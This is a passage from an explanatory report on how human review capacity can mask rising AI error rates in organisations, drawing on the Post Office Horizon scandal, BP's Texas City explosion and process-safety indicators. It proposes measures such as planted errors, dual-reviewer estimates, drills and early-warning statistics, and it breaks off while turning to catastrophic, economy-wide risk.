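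Sub-postmasters did complain, but many later told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry that the helpline had assured them nobody else was having such problems. Commonwealth Bank's employees worked together and had a union, whereas sub-postmasters were scattered across thousands of branches and for years had little way of finding one another. Alan Bates, who refused to cover an unexplained shortfall at a branch in Wales, lost his contract in 2003. The magazine Computer Weekly did not publish several sub-postmasters' stories together until 2009, the year Bates and others formed a campaign group.

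For individuals, harm did rise abruptly when their money ran out. Once they could no longer hide or repay a shortfall, the Post Office suspended them, demanded the money or took them to court. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon, and the Post Office itself had prosecuted many of them. The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, found in the first volume of its final report, published in July 2025, that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

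Masking was not the only cause of this. Williams also found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Because there is no reliable count of Horizon's errors over time, the case is evidence that slack can hide a persistent fault, but not that the fault was growing.

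The problem also continued after it was publicized. In 2024 YouGov surveyed serving sub-postmasters for the inquiry, and about seven in ten said they had seen an unexplained discrepancy since January 2020. Most of those with shortfalls usually used the branch's money or sorted the matter out themselves.

A company could pass its AI's errors on to people outside the company in the same way. When a customer spends an hour getting a wrong bill corrected, or a seller gives up on an appeal, they bear the consequences of a mistake that may never appear in the company's log. Counting staff corrections would miss these errors.

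### How the cases compare

| Case | Was a problem growing? | Did slack hide it? | Did harm jump when slack ran out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Disputed, with no public counts | No evidence | Four incidents in a week, but no known link to slack |
| Meta's code | Yes, incidents rose 40% | No, engineers raised concerns by March | Unknown |
| Video platform | Yes, per release | From users, but not from the developer | No |
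| Ford | Recalls reached a record | Delay is a better explanation | No |
| Commonwealth Bank | Yes, calls rose | From managers, for a few weeks | No, the bank reversed its decision first |
| Meta's moderation | Disputed | Possibly | No evidence so far |
| Horizon | Unknown | Yes, for years | Yes, for individual sub-postmasters |

None of these cases answers yes to all three questions. The Waymo blackout comes closer on the last one, but not on the first.

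The second column of answers is the hardest to reconcile with the argument that slack hides failures. When a problem was clearly growing in a recent AI deployment, someone inside the company usually noticed within months, but had more trouble getting a manager to believe them.

### Which cases become public

Seven cases are too few to estimate how often slack hides AI failures, and they are not a random sample. Suppose that 1,000 companies deploy AI and 50 of them suffer a sudden failure. If journalists report half of those failures and 1% of the other deployments, the public will hear about 25 sudden failures and about ten other cases. Roughly seven in ten of the published cases will be sudden failures, although only one company in 20 had one. (These numbers are also invented.)

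The same selection leaves out the companies that matter most to the argument, those whose staff are still able to make up for the errors of an AI that is getting worse. A failure enters the record only after somebody notices it. The cases above therefore over-represent problems that somebody noticed early, and they don't show that companies usually notice such problems.

The claim that slack hides AI failures is untestable if an outage counts as evidence that slack ran out and a year without outages counts as evidence that slack is still hiding the damage. Some deployments must have no visible failures because they work.

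Companies and their critics also choose which stories to tell. Ford's executives talked about their veteran engineers when the company was about to top a quality survey. A carmaker that had hired 350 veterans and stayed in 10th place would have had little reason to talk about them. Commonwealth Bank's mistake became public because a union wanted it known, and what is known about Amazon and Meta came largely from internal documents leaked to reporters. Similar problems at companies without a union or a leak may never become public.

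A fairer test would choose companies before anyone knows how their deployments will turn out, and record both the errors that get through and the work people do to catch the rest. The study of 802 developers at one software company came fairly close, but its data end in April 2026. That may be too early to tell whether the company, which now does less human review, is using up its slack or needs less of it.

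## Measuring how hard the safeguards are working

Oil refineries and chemical plants count how often their safeguards are triggered, a record missing from most of these AI cases. Many refineries and plants adopted this practice after an explosion at a refinery where managers had relied on the wrong number.

Safety specialists divide such measurements into leading and lagging indicators. A leading indicator, such as the number of repairs at the claims office's correction desk, changes before serious harm occurs. A lagging indicator counts harm already done, such as injuries or wrong payments that reached customers. Lagging indicators can stay flat while slack is absorbing errors.

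### The "best ever" injury rate

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without draining any. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), the liquid was 158 feet deep 16 minutes before the explosion, but the control system showed 7.9 feet. A separate high-level alarm never sounded. Liquid gushed from a stack and its vapor ignited. The explosion and fires killed 15 people and injured 180.

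Eight months earlier, managers had told a visiting BP executive that the refinery's injury rate was its "best ever". But as Hopkins (2009) points out in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, most workplace injuries come from things like falls and vehicle accidents, so the rate is a poor measure of the risk of an explosion. Nobody in aviation would judge flight safety by how often an airline's employees get hurt. BP's rate also counted a death the same as any other recordable injury.

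More direct measures of the danger were getting worse. Leaks and other unplanned releases rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. In more than three-quarters of the tower's startups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range of the gauge, and in nearly half it had stayed there for over an hour. Operators didn't report this, and managers didn't look for it in the computer's records.

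The injury rate also affected decisions. BP's vice president for refining safety said that executives had considered stepping in at Texas City but held back because injuries had fallen.

Still, those in charge had other warnings. Three workers died at the refinery in 2004. Consultants who surveyed employees late that year found an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents", and the site's own safety plan for 2005 warned that the refinery would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months. BP cut its capital budget anyway. Better indicators would have removed one excuse for inaction but might not have changed the outcome.

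### Counting the times a safeguard worked

After the explosion, the CSB recommended that the oil industry and its main union develop standard measures of process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases. The CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* describes how this led to the American Petroleum Institute (API) standard *Recommended Practice 754* (RP 754). The current edition (2021) sorts indicators into four tiers. The last column of the table below gives a rough equivalent for the claims office.

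| Tier | What a refinery counts | What the claims office could count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with more serious consequences | Wrong decisions that cause a customer serious loss |
| 2 | Releases with less serious consequences | Wrong decisions that reach a customer but do less harm |
| 3 | Demands on safety systems, breaches of safe operating limits | Errors that clerks catch, weeks when the desk is nearly full |
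| 4 | Whether inspections, training and drills happen on schedule | Whether audits and reviewer training happen on schedule |

Tier 3 is the closest match to the argument about slack. *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022), a companion guide from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, counts it as a near miss when a pressure-relief valve opens as it should, since the valve worked but the plant needed it. Similarly, when a clerk at the insurer corrects an AI's mistake, the safeguard has worked but was needed.

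Companies report the top two tiers publicly. They use the lower two tiers inside each plant, because those counts depend too much on the plant's own equipment to be compared with another plant's. Counts of AI corrections would have the same limitation. Comparing one insurer's 300 corrections a week with another's 500 would reveal little, but either company could learn from its own trend.

The standard is voluntary, but it spread quickly. Keim (2012), in *Process Safety Performance Indicators for the Refining & Petrochemical Industries*, reported that companies with 92% of US refining capacity had submitted data for 2011.

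CCPS notes that the number of reported near misses often rises at first in a new reporting program, because people become more willing to report. An insurer that starts logging corrections should therefore expect some early growth in the count that is unrelated to the AI.

Hopkins doubts that the distinction between leading and lagging indicators is very useful. He shows that official documents apply it inconsistently, so an alarm failing a test can count as either. A clerk's correction of an AI error is just as ambiguous, since it comes after the AI's failure but before any harm to the customer. Hopkins cares more about whether the events are frequent enough to give a meaningful rate. An industry may have enough deaths each year to show a trend, but a single site can go years without one and has to count something more common. Similarly, a national regulator might be able to track serious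 harm from AI medical notes when a single clinic could not.

*Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, recommends one leading and one lagging indicator for every important safeguard. For the correction desk, the leading indicator could be the share of test errors that clerks catch, and the lagging indicator could be the number of real errors that customers later find. If the desk does well on the tests while customers keep finding errors, the tests are probably too easy.

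### Seven measures for AI

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Error load | Whether the AI is making more work for its safeguards | Staff can count only the errors they notice |
| Correction time per case | Whether errors are getting harder to fix | It also falls when people rush |
| Utilization of reviewers | How close the team is to its limit | A weekly average can hide overloaded days |
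| Backlog age | Work the team isn't getting to | Staff can shorten the backlog by approving cases unread |
| Overrides | How often reviewers reject the AI's answer | A fall can mean a better AI or weaker review |
| Overtime | Capacity that depends on people working longer | Unpaid hours don't appear on the payroll |
| Reliance on a few experts | How much capacity would leave with one person | The log may credit whoever closed the case, not the colleague who solved it |

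Error load and correction time are more useful together. If the desk repairs 300 errors a week at 20 minutes each, the work takes 100 hours. If the average repair time then rises to 30 minutes, 300 errors take 150 hours, but a chart of weekly errors would not show the increase.

RP 754 divides serious incidents by hours worked so that large and small companies can compare themselves. For the desk, the total matters more than the rate, because errors can increase with volume even if the AI's error rate doesn't change.

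A backlog can look healthy if managers measure only finished work. A team that completes 95 of 100 cases within a day and leaves the five hardest untouched for a month can still report an average completion time of less than a day. Managers would see the problem if they also tracked the age of the oldest open case.

Overrides are the hardest to interpret. If reviewers reject only answers that are wrong, then:

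override rate = AI's error rate × reviewers' catch rate

An override rate of 4% could mean the AI gets 5% of cases wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, so 1% of cases end up wrong. It could also mean the AI gets 10% wrong and reviewers catch 40% of the errors, which leaves 6% wrong. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest also tracking how long reviewers spend on each case and how many planted errors they find.

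Overtime would have been a useful warning sign at Texas City, where some workers in key roles had worked 12-hour shifts for up to 39 days in a row. The CSB concluded that fatigue probably contributed to the disaster. Overtime can be harmless during a short busy period, so the number of consecutive weeks with overtime is a better warning than the total for one week. If a manager simply bans overtime, the figure will fall to zero but the work will remain.

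A company can measure its reliance on experts by counting the work that only one person can do. Suppose one of the desk's ten clerks handles 150 difficult repairs a week that nobody else knows how to do. If that clerk leaves, the desk's weekly capacity falls from 500 repairs to 350, although it has lost only a tenth of its staff. Some specialization is efficient, so training a substitute is a better response than dividing the work equally.

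A company could still repeat BP's mistake by counting trivial and dangerous corrections together. CCPS weights the consequences of the most serious releases at 1, 3, 9 or 27 points. Suppose a clinic uses the lowest and highest of these weights, giving a clumsy phrase in an AI note 1 point and a wrong drug 27. In one month, doctors correct 90 phrases and no drugs, so the score is 90. The next month, they correct 63 phrases and three drugs, and the score rises by 60% to 144 even though total corrections fall by 27%. The weights are arbitrary, and a separate count of dangerous errors might be easier to understand.

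### An alarm at 70%

Suppose the claims office decides to act when its desk reaches 70% utilization. The desk can repair 500 errors a week, so the threshold is 350 errors a week, which it reaches in week 15. The desk doesn't reach full capacity until week 30, so managers have 15 weeks to fix the AI or add staff before any error escapes.

The alarm would also catch the budget cut that reduced the desk's capacity to 350 in week 10. Utilization would jump immediately from 60% to 86%, while escaped errors stayed at zero.

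There is nothing special about 70%. The right level depends on how fast errors are growing and how long the office needs to respond:

latest safe alarm = capacity − (weekly growth × weeks needed to respond)

If errors grow by ten a week and it takes ten weeks to hire and train clerks, the office must start hiring by the time it has 400 errors a week, or 80% utilization. If errors grow by 20 a week, it must start at 300, or 60%, and an alarm at 70% would come two and a half weeks too late. An alarm like this would not give weeks of warning before a sudden surge like the one Waymo's remote staff faced in the blackout.

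The alarm also depends on clerks finding the errors. If they start to skim and catch only half, 400 errors will produce 200 repairs, and the desk will seem to be at 40% of its capacity. The office therefore needs a way to estimate how many errors its clerks miss.

### Planting errors

One way is to slip cases with known errors into the clerks' ordinary work. If they catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their estimated catch rate is 80%. If they also correct 400 real errors in the same period, then:

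estimated real errors = 400 ÷ 0.8 = 500

About 100 real errors therefore escaped. With only 50 planted errors, though, the catch rate is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly 67% to 89%, so about 50 to 200 real errors may have escaped. Catching 160 of 200 planted errors would narrow that range to about 70 to 140.

Small tests are even worse at detecting change. If clerks catch 40 of 50 planted errors in one quarter and 35 of 50 in the next, the drop could easily be due to chance. To have a good chance of detecting a real fall from 80% to 70%, the office would need almost 300 planted errors in each quarter.

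Airports have used this method for more than two decades. Threat image projection software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, and a message afterwards tells the screener that the threat was fictional. Real bombs are too rare to show how many a screener would miss. But the method works only if somebody collects the results. In 2016 the US Government Accountability Office found that the Transportation Security Administration's data from these tests were incomplete.

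Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. If clerks correct 400 real errors and catch 80% of the planted ones, applying that rate to real errors suggests that 100 escaped. But if clerks catch only 60% of real errors, there were about 667, and 267 escaped. Past mistakes that reached customers make better tests because clerks have already missed them once, though they still leave out mistakes that nobody has discovered.

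The tests may also raise the catch rate they are meant to measure. People miss more errors when errors are rare, so frequent planted errors could keep clerks more alert than usual, and their catch rate might drop once the tests stop. If clerks miss a planted error, the office also has to remove it before it affects a real claim.

### Two reviewers, one estimate

Another method uses only real errors. Two clerks check the same claims without seeing each other's work. One finds 40 errors, and the other finds 30, including 20 that the first also found.

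The clerk who found 30 errors in all found 20 of the other's 40, or half. If that clerk finds half of all errors, the 30 must be half the total:

estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

The clerks found 50 different errors between them (40 + 30 − 20), which leaves about ten that neither found. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way. They tag and release some fish, then see what share of a later catch has tags.

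The calculation assumes that each clerk is equally likely to catch an error whether or not the other caught it. In practice, some errors are easy for everyone to catch and some are hard for everyone. Suppose there are 100 errors, and each clerk independently catches 90% of the 40 easy ones and 20% of the 60 hard ones. On average, each finds 48, and about 35 of those are found by both. The formula then gives a total of about 66. Together the clerks have found about 61 different errors, so they seem to have missed about five, when they missed about 39.

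The estimate is too low because shared blind spots make the two lists overlap more than they would if the clerks' errors were independent. An error that neither clerk could notice doesn't affect the calculation. Two AI reviewers would often have the same problem, since different models tend to make similar mistakes. But if one clerk checks mostly amounts and the other mostly names, their lists will rarely overlap and the estimate will be too high.

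Chance also affects the estimate. If the clerks in the original example had both found 15 of the same errors instead of 20, the estimate would be 80, and with 25 it would be 48. So the method is better for showing that reviewers miss a lot than for proving that they miss very little.

### Tests with known answers

A company can measure the AI's own accuracy by regularly running it on cases with known answers. Clerks don't correct these results, so they can't hide a decline.

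Suppose the claims office keeps 1,000 old claims that its experts have settled, and the AI gets 20 of them wrong. If an updated version gets 40 wrong, the office can reject the update before it handles any new claims. But an update could also fix 15 of the old errors and make 15 new ones, leaving the total at 20. Clerks may miss more of the new errors if they have never had to look for that kind, so the office should also compare the two versions' answers case by case.

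Testing the model on a fixed set of old claims would miss a rise in errors caused by a changing mix of claims. An unchanged model will keep getting about 2% of the old claims wrong while its error rate on new ones climbs to 6%.

The office therefore needs to check recent claims too. If its experts settle 200 randomly chosen new claims each week, they should find about four AI errors a week at the start, eight by week 20 and 12 by week 40. The weekly counts will vary, but totals over a month or two should show the trend. These checks take up experts' time, and a busy office may be tempted to drop them just when they are most useful.

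Shelby recommends deciding in advance what model error rate the company will treat as a service failure. The insurer might set that limit at 4%, which would make it harder for managers to get used to rising errors.

### What regulators require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, to monitor how the systems perform in use. Companies that use the systems must monitor them too, and the people overseeing them must be able to stay aware of the risk of relying on them too much. But these duties are not yet in force. Shelby describes a provisional agreement from May 2026 that delays the main high-risk obligations until December 2027 for uses like credit scoring, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

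Britain's Financial Conduct Authority applies its existing resilience rules to AI and has chosen not to write AI-specific ones. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to monitor how their models perform, and it wrote that guidance with AI in mind. In September 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration asked for public comment on ways to measure how AI medical devices perform in real use, but the request created no new duties.

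These rules and proposals mostly cover the AI's performance, and none specifically requires a company to measure how close its reviewers are to their limit.

### When people manage the number

If a company sets a target for fewer overrides, its reviewers can meet it by approving whatever the AI produces. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Paying reviewers a bonus for each override gives them a reason to reject correct answers. If the company sets a minimum review time, reviewers can meet it by leaving a case open while they do something else.

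Incentives also affected the figures at Texas City. The refinery completed 95% of its process safety action items on time in 2002 but only 79% in 2004. Its process safety manager said the rate had fallen since the measure stopped counting toward bonuses in 2003. The bonuses may have led people to do the work, or only to report it as done. The CSB found that staff had a "check the box" habit of signing off on steps that nobody had completed. After a fire in 2004, BP's own investigators concluded that "the incentives used in this workplace may encourage hiding mistakes".

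Hopkins distinguishes between carrying out a test and passing it. A plant can inspect every alarm on schedule and find that many don't work. An insurer can easily raise the share of claims it reviews without improving anything. The share of planted errors that clerks catch is harder to fake, at least if they can't recognize the planted cases or warn each other about them.

It helps if the people who run the tests don't report to the manager whose results depend on those tests, and if clerks don't lose pay or status for logging a mistake. The insurer can also compare how often clerks override the AI with how many planted errors they catch, since the two measures are difficult to manipulate together. If overrides fall and clerks still catch 80% of planted errors, the AI has probably improved, but if the catch rate falls too, the clerks have probably stopped checking as carefully.

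## Drills and statistical warning signs

Routine measures of the correction desk can't show how its clerks would cope with twice as many errors, or how the office would manage without its AI, because neither has happened yet. A company can find out by deliberately removing some slack and watching what goes wrong. It can also study how its figures fluctuate, since in some systems the fluctuations change as the system nears a threshold.

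### Lowering the stock to find the faults

Factories have deliberately removed slack for decades. Their slack is often a pile of parts between two machines. If the pile holds five hours' worth of parts, the first machine can break down for an hour a day without stopping the second, so there is little pressure to repair it properly. With only half an hour's worth, the same breakdown stops the line.

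To explain how inventory hides problems, DePaul University compares a company to a ship and its inventory to the water beneath it. When managers lower the water, the ship hits rocks, which represent problems such as defective materials. Managers remove the rocks and lower the water again. Gemba Academy's *Tips for Lean Managers* adds that inventory hides the same problems that made managers want to hold it.

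Taiichi Ohno, who developed Toyota's production system, controlled stock with kanban, which are cards attached to parts and used as work orders. Fewer cards mean less stock. According to Athenarium's *Enduring lessons in business, production, and management from Taiichi Ohno*, one kanban rule is that reducing the number of cards makes the system more sensitive and reveals existing problems.

### Outages on purpose

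Google has done something similar with Chubby, a service that its other programs use to coordinate. Google's *Service Level Objectives* explains that the worldwide version of Chubby failed so rarely that engineers began building services on the assumption that it never would. When it did fail, those services failed too, often in ways that users noticed.

Google's remedy was to take Chubby down deliberately in any quarter when real failures hadn't pushed its availability below target. Anyone who has recently built a service that can't work without Chubby then learns of the dependency fairly soon. The downtime can be short, since a target of 99.95%, which Google has published for a different service, allows about 65 minutes a quarter.

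These outages correct people's expectations, whereas fault injection mainly tests whether a system's protections work. Engineers break one component and see whether the rest can cope. Netflix's Chaos Monkey, for example, shuts down servers at random during working hours, when engineers are available to respond. Planting wrong claims among a clerk's ordinary work similarly tests whether the clerk catches them.

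Some companies may now depend on AI the way Google's engineers depended on Chubby. *How do you respond when your AI tooling and models fail?*, a webinar announcement from incident.io, claims that most engineering teams haven't treated AI models as dependencies that can fail like any other. incident.io sells incident-handling tools, so it has an interest in that conclusion. *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) advises organizations to plan for an AI shutdown. But if nobody practises the plan, it may stop working long before anyone needs it.

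### Two drills for the claims office

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends that people who oversee AI should regularly do the underlying work without it, and suggests moving staff between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. It is a position paper that argues for these exercises but does not test them. The Polish colonoscopy study relied on days without AI, which is a hint that such exercises could be informative.

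The claims office could start by switching its AI off for one day. Suppose about 2,000 claims arrive each day and staff complete 600 by hand, leaving a backlog of 1,400. If the office can handle 2,200 claims a day once the AI is back, it clears 200 of the backlog each day and recovers in seven working days. If staff complete 600 again in a second drill a year later but recovery takes 14 days, the office has lost half its spare capacity.

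The second drill halves review capacity for a week, but only on low-value claims. Suppose these claims produce 120 AI errors a week and the desk normally has enough clerks to repair 200. With half the clerks, utilization rises from 60% to 120%, the same level it would reach if the AI made twice as many errors. The desk will predictably fall 20 errors behind, but the drill shows how the clerks react, for example whether they skim claims or stop logging their repairs. The office should hold the payments until a full team has checked them, so that errors missed during the drill don't affect customers.

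| What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Time until someone finishes the first claim by hand | Expired logins, missing instructions, forgotten steps |
| Claims finished per hour | How much of the normal work people can do unaided |
| Errors found in a full check afterwards | Whether accuracy falls without the AI or under pressure |
| Days until the backlog is back to normal | How much spare capacity is left |
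| Whom people ask for help | Reliance on a few experts |

The office should write its stopping rules before the drill starts. It might end a drill if the oldest claim has waited three days, or if a storm brings a rush of claims. Any clerk should be able to call a halt, as the most junior sailor could on the aircraft carriers. Where a mistake could injure someone, old cases or a simulator are safer than live work.

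### Permanent cuts or temporary ones

A lean manufacturer might object that such drills are too gentle. People can work unusually hard for a day when they know the drill will end at five o'clock, so a team that copes with it might not cope with a month of the same conditions. A drill also doesn't force anyone to fix the problems it reveals, whereas after a permanent cut in stock, the line keeps stopping until somebody repairs the machine.

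But the factory method relies on the line stopping when parts run out, which alerts everyone to the problem. The claims office keeps paying claims, including the wrong ones, when its reviewers run out of time. A permanent cut in review, like the earlier cut to the correction desk, can therefore remove the protection weeks before it exposes the fault.

The office could get closer to the factory's situation by making unreviewed claims wait. A shortage of reviewers would then show up as a queue instead of wrong payments. Delays hurt customers too, but customers waiting for money tend to complain, which would help the office notice the shortage.

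Short, repeated drills seem better than a permanent cut for most AI checks. They cost less and do less damage if something goes wrong, but they also reveal less, and each result goes out of date. A quarterly drill would uncover an expired login within about three months, though it could easily miss a gradual loss of skill.

### Why recovery slows down

The time the office takes to recover from a drill is an example of a more general warning sign. Near some thresholds, a system recovers more slowly from a small disturbance because the forces that restore it are weakening, which scientists call critical slowing down. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues reviewed the idea in 2009 in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* and pointed out that a small test shock can reveal the recovery rate without risk of pushing the system over the threshold.

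Test shocks are often impractical, but most systems receive small shocks all the time. A simple model shows how these can carry the same information:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + noise

Here x(t) is how far something, such as a backlog, is from its normal level in week t. The number a is the share of that deviation left a week later, and the noise is the new week's random shock, with variance (a measure of spread) s². A backlog of 100 extra claims shrinks to 50 after one week and 25 after two if a is 0.5, but only to 90 and then 81 if a is 0.9.

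Each week's variance is made up of what remains from the week before plus the new shock. Multiplying a quantity by a multiplies its variance by a², so once the variance has settled at some value V, V = a²V + s². Rearranging gives:

variance of x = s²/(1 − a²)

| a | Weeks for a shock to shrink by half | Variance of x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.33s² |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.26s² |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 10.26s² |

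If a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance of the backlog becomes about four times as large, even though the weekly shocks stay the same size. Successive readings also become more alike, because more of each one carries over into the next. In this model, the correlation between one reading and the next, known as lag-1 autocorrelation, equals a. As a approaches 1, shocks hardly fade and the variance grows without limit.

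### A drone that hides its damage

The experiment closest to the argument about slack used drones. In *Early warning signals for loss of control*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) trimmed propeller blades and recorded 247 flights with no damage, 10% damage or 15% damage. The controller compensated so well that with 10% damage the drone flew almost exactly like an undamaged one. The drone lost control occasionally at 15% damage in demanding conditions, and consistently near 30%.

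The autocorrelation of the drones' rotor speeds rose with damage. A reading from a drone with 10% damage was higher than one from an undamaged drone 59% of the time, rising to 76% with 15% damage. Chance would give 50%, so a single reading is very weak evidence of 10% damage, and the trend is visible only across many readings.

Van Beers and his colleagues suggest measuring what the controller does, because that is where the strain appears. The control wheel on Flight 006, for example, showed the autopilot's strain. The claims office would measure repairs or review hours, since the finished claims may look perfect. The method needs a record of healthy behavior for comparison, and it doesn't show how far away the threshold is.

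Evidence also comes from natural systems. Scheffer and colleagues cite a study that found rising autocorrelation before all eight of the abrupt climate changes it examined. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), researchers gradually added predators to a lake over three years and monitored an adjacent lake for comparison. Warning signs appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing.

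### False alarms and missed transitions

In *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024) found 229 papers that applied such signals to real data. About 68% reported success, 3.4% reported failure, and the rest were mixed or inconclusive. But Dakos and colleagues warn that journals favor positive results and that most of the studies looked back at transitions researchers already knew about.

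Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, tested how often the signals would be wrong. They used a simulated population, an experiment on water fleas and a record of ancient ice ages. For each, they fitted one model of a stable system and one of a system approaching a threshold, then simulated 500 histories from each model. They could then count how often they could use rising variance to distinguish the stable system from the one approaching a threshold.

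| Data | Readings | Crashes caught with 5% false alarms | False alarms if the test must catch 90% of crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 49% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5.0% | 81% |
| Ice ages | 121 | 5.4% | 93% |

An alarm that went off at random 5% of the time would also catch 5% of crashes, so rising variance was almost useless in two of the three cases. A method that compared how well the two models fitted the data did better, catching 61%, 34% and 100% of crashes in the three cases. Conditions were favorable because the test assumed a kind of threshold that does produce slowing down.

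Even a test that matched the best of the variance results would give mostly false alarms in a large company. Suppose the company monitors 1,000 teams and 50 of them are close to a threshold. If the test catches 25% of those 50 and gives false alarms for 5% of the others, it would raise about 60 alarms, of which about 13 would be real.

Some systems also give misleading signals. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show the warning signs but never have a sudden transition. An ordinary queue is ambiguous for a related reason, since it recovers more slowly as it nears capacity whether or not a collapse would follow.

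Other thresholds give no such sign. A large enough shock can push a healthy system past its threshold, which is roughly what the San Francisco blackout did to Waymo's remote staff. According to *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026), recovery can speed up before some transitions, so that variance and autocorrelation fall. *Entropy Collapse* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that AI models trained on their own output lose variety suddenly, without this kind of warning. Measuring the wrong variables can also hide a real signal. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that in a system with many variables, the stable ones can mask the change.

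The claims office's limited desk would show no warning sign either. Until the desk is full, no backlog carries over from week to week, so successive readings are unrelated except for the steady growth in errors.

### Too slow for an office?

The statistics also need a lot of data. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, a study of an ocean current, calculates that when 50 years of data would be enough to detect a rise in variance, detecting a rise in autocorrelation would take about 75 years.

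Offices have a similar problem, although they change faster than oceans. The uncertainty in an estimate of a from n readings is roughly √((1 − a²)/n), so a team would need about 250 readings at each level to have a good chance of telling a = 0.5 from a = 0.7. At one reading per working day, that takes about a year before the change and another year after it. The claims desk is full after 30 weeks, before the second set of readings would be complete. A plain count of its repairs rises by half in the first ten weeks.

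Nobody appears to have published a test of critical slowing down in a team that checks AI output, or in an organization running out of slack. About 12% of the papers Dakos and colleagues found were in the social sciences, on subjects such as politics, transport and financial markets.

The closest evidence comes from small groups and individuals. Hill, Den Hartigh and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Resilience Losses in Dyadic Team Performance*, asked 42 pairs of people to perform a rhythmic pointing task. Larger fluctuations signaled sudden changes in their performance, but autocorrelation did not. In *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026), autocorrelation gave a warning in 51.7% of the student records examined. That figure would be much more informative alongside the false-alarm rate among students who stayed.

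For now, an office would probably learn more from timing its recovery after a drill than from looking for statistical warning signs. A drill is a shock of known size and date, so the office can measure its recovery rate directly instead of inferring it from random fluctuations.

### What a clean record shows

A company may also take comfort from never having had a serious failure. How much comfort is justified depends on how many chances there were for one. If each of n independent trials has a probability p of failing, the chance that none fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

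(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If experts check 300 random claims and find no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. In an office that handles 10,000 claims a week, that would be 100 serious errors.

Drills are much rarer than claims, so a clean record of drills is weaker evidence. For small n, the exact formula is more accurate than 3/n. After 12 quarterly drills without a failure, it gives an upper bound of 22% on the failure rate, so three years of success are compatible with a fallback that fails about one time in five.

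The bound also assumes that the trials are independent and that somebody would have noticed a failure. Three hundred claims on the same confusing form are closer to one trial than to 300. The bound holds only while conditions stay the same, so the count has to restart after a switch to a new model, a different mix of claims or a smaller team.

Slack makes that last condition easy to overlook. In its first 30 weeks, the claims office with the limited desk handles 300,000 claims and lets no errors through. If conditions had stayed the same, the bound would be one escaped error per 100,000 claims. But the AI is getting worse throughout, and by week 40 one claim in 100 is wrong, which is 1,000 times that bound.

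## Whether the argument extends to catastrophic risk

If the claims office's AI makes more errors than its correction desk can fix, some customers get wrong payments and the insurer loses money, but the rest of the country is unaffected. A catastrophe would mean severe, hard-to-reverse harm across a whole society. The argument about slack needs more premises to show that this could happen.

For a start, the failing work has to be essential. People can put up with insurance mistakes for much longer than they can go without electricity or a working payment system. The other premises are these:

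- Many organizations lose their ability to absorb AI errors at about the same time.
- They depend on the same reserves, or on reserves that run out for the same reason.
- Recovery is slow, because the people and institutions that could have put things right no longer have the skills.

The chance of many firms failing at once depends heavily on whether their failures are independent. Suppose a country has 20 insurers, each with a 5% chance of a serious AI failure in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more insurers fail in the same year is about one in 90 million. If instead half of each insurer's risk comes from an AI provider that all 20 use, they will all fail together about once every 40 years. Each insurer's own risk is still about 5%, so no insurer could tell the difference from its own records.

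Reserves can overlap in the same way. If each insurer plans to call in ten temporary clerks from the same agency, and the agency has 50, the plan works when five insurers need clerks at once but not when 20 do. If the insurers rehearsed on different days, every rehearsal could succeed without revealing the shortage. Hospitals had this problem in early 2020. Each could normally order more masks when it ran low, but that spring they all ran low at once, and China, which made about half the world's masks, needed them too.

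The speed of recovery decides whether a bad week becomes a bad year. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers at airlines, banks and hospitals. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. But CrowdStrike reported six days later that more than 97% of its Windows sensors were back online. So many organizations can fail together without a catastrophe if enough people still know how to fix the problem. (That failure was also obvious within minutes, so nothing was masking it.)

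### When one essential step breaks

Economists can estimate how far the damage from one failing step, which they call a weak link, can spread. According to *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the Challenger disaster partly inspired Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model, named after the shuttle's rubber seals. In this model, output depends heavily on the worst-performing essential step. For example, a hospital with ten times as many surgeons can't do more operations if it has run out of sterile instruments.

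Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this to the whole economy. In a simple version of their model, total output Y depends on the output Yᵢ of each task:

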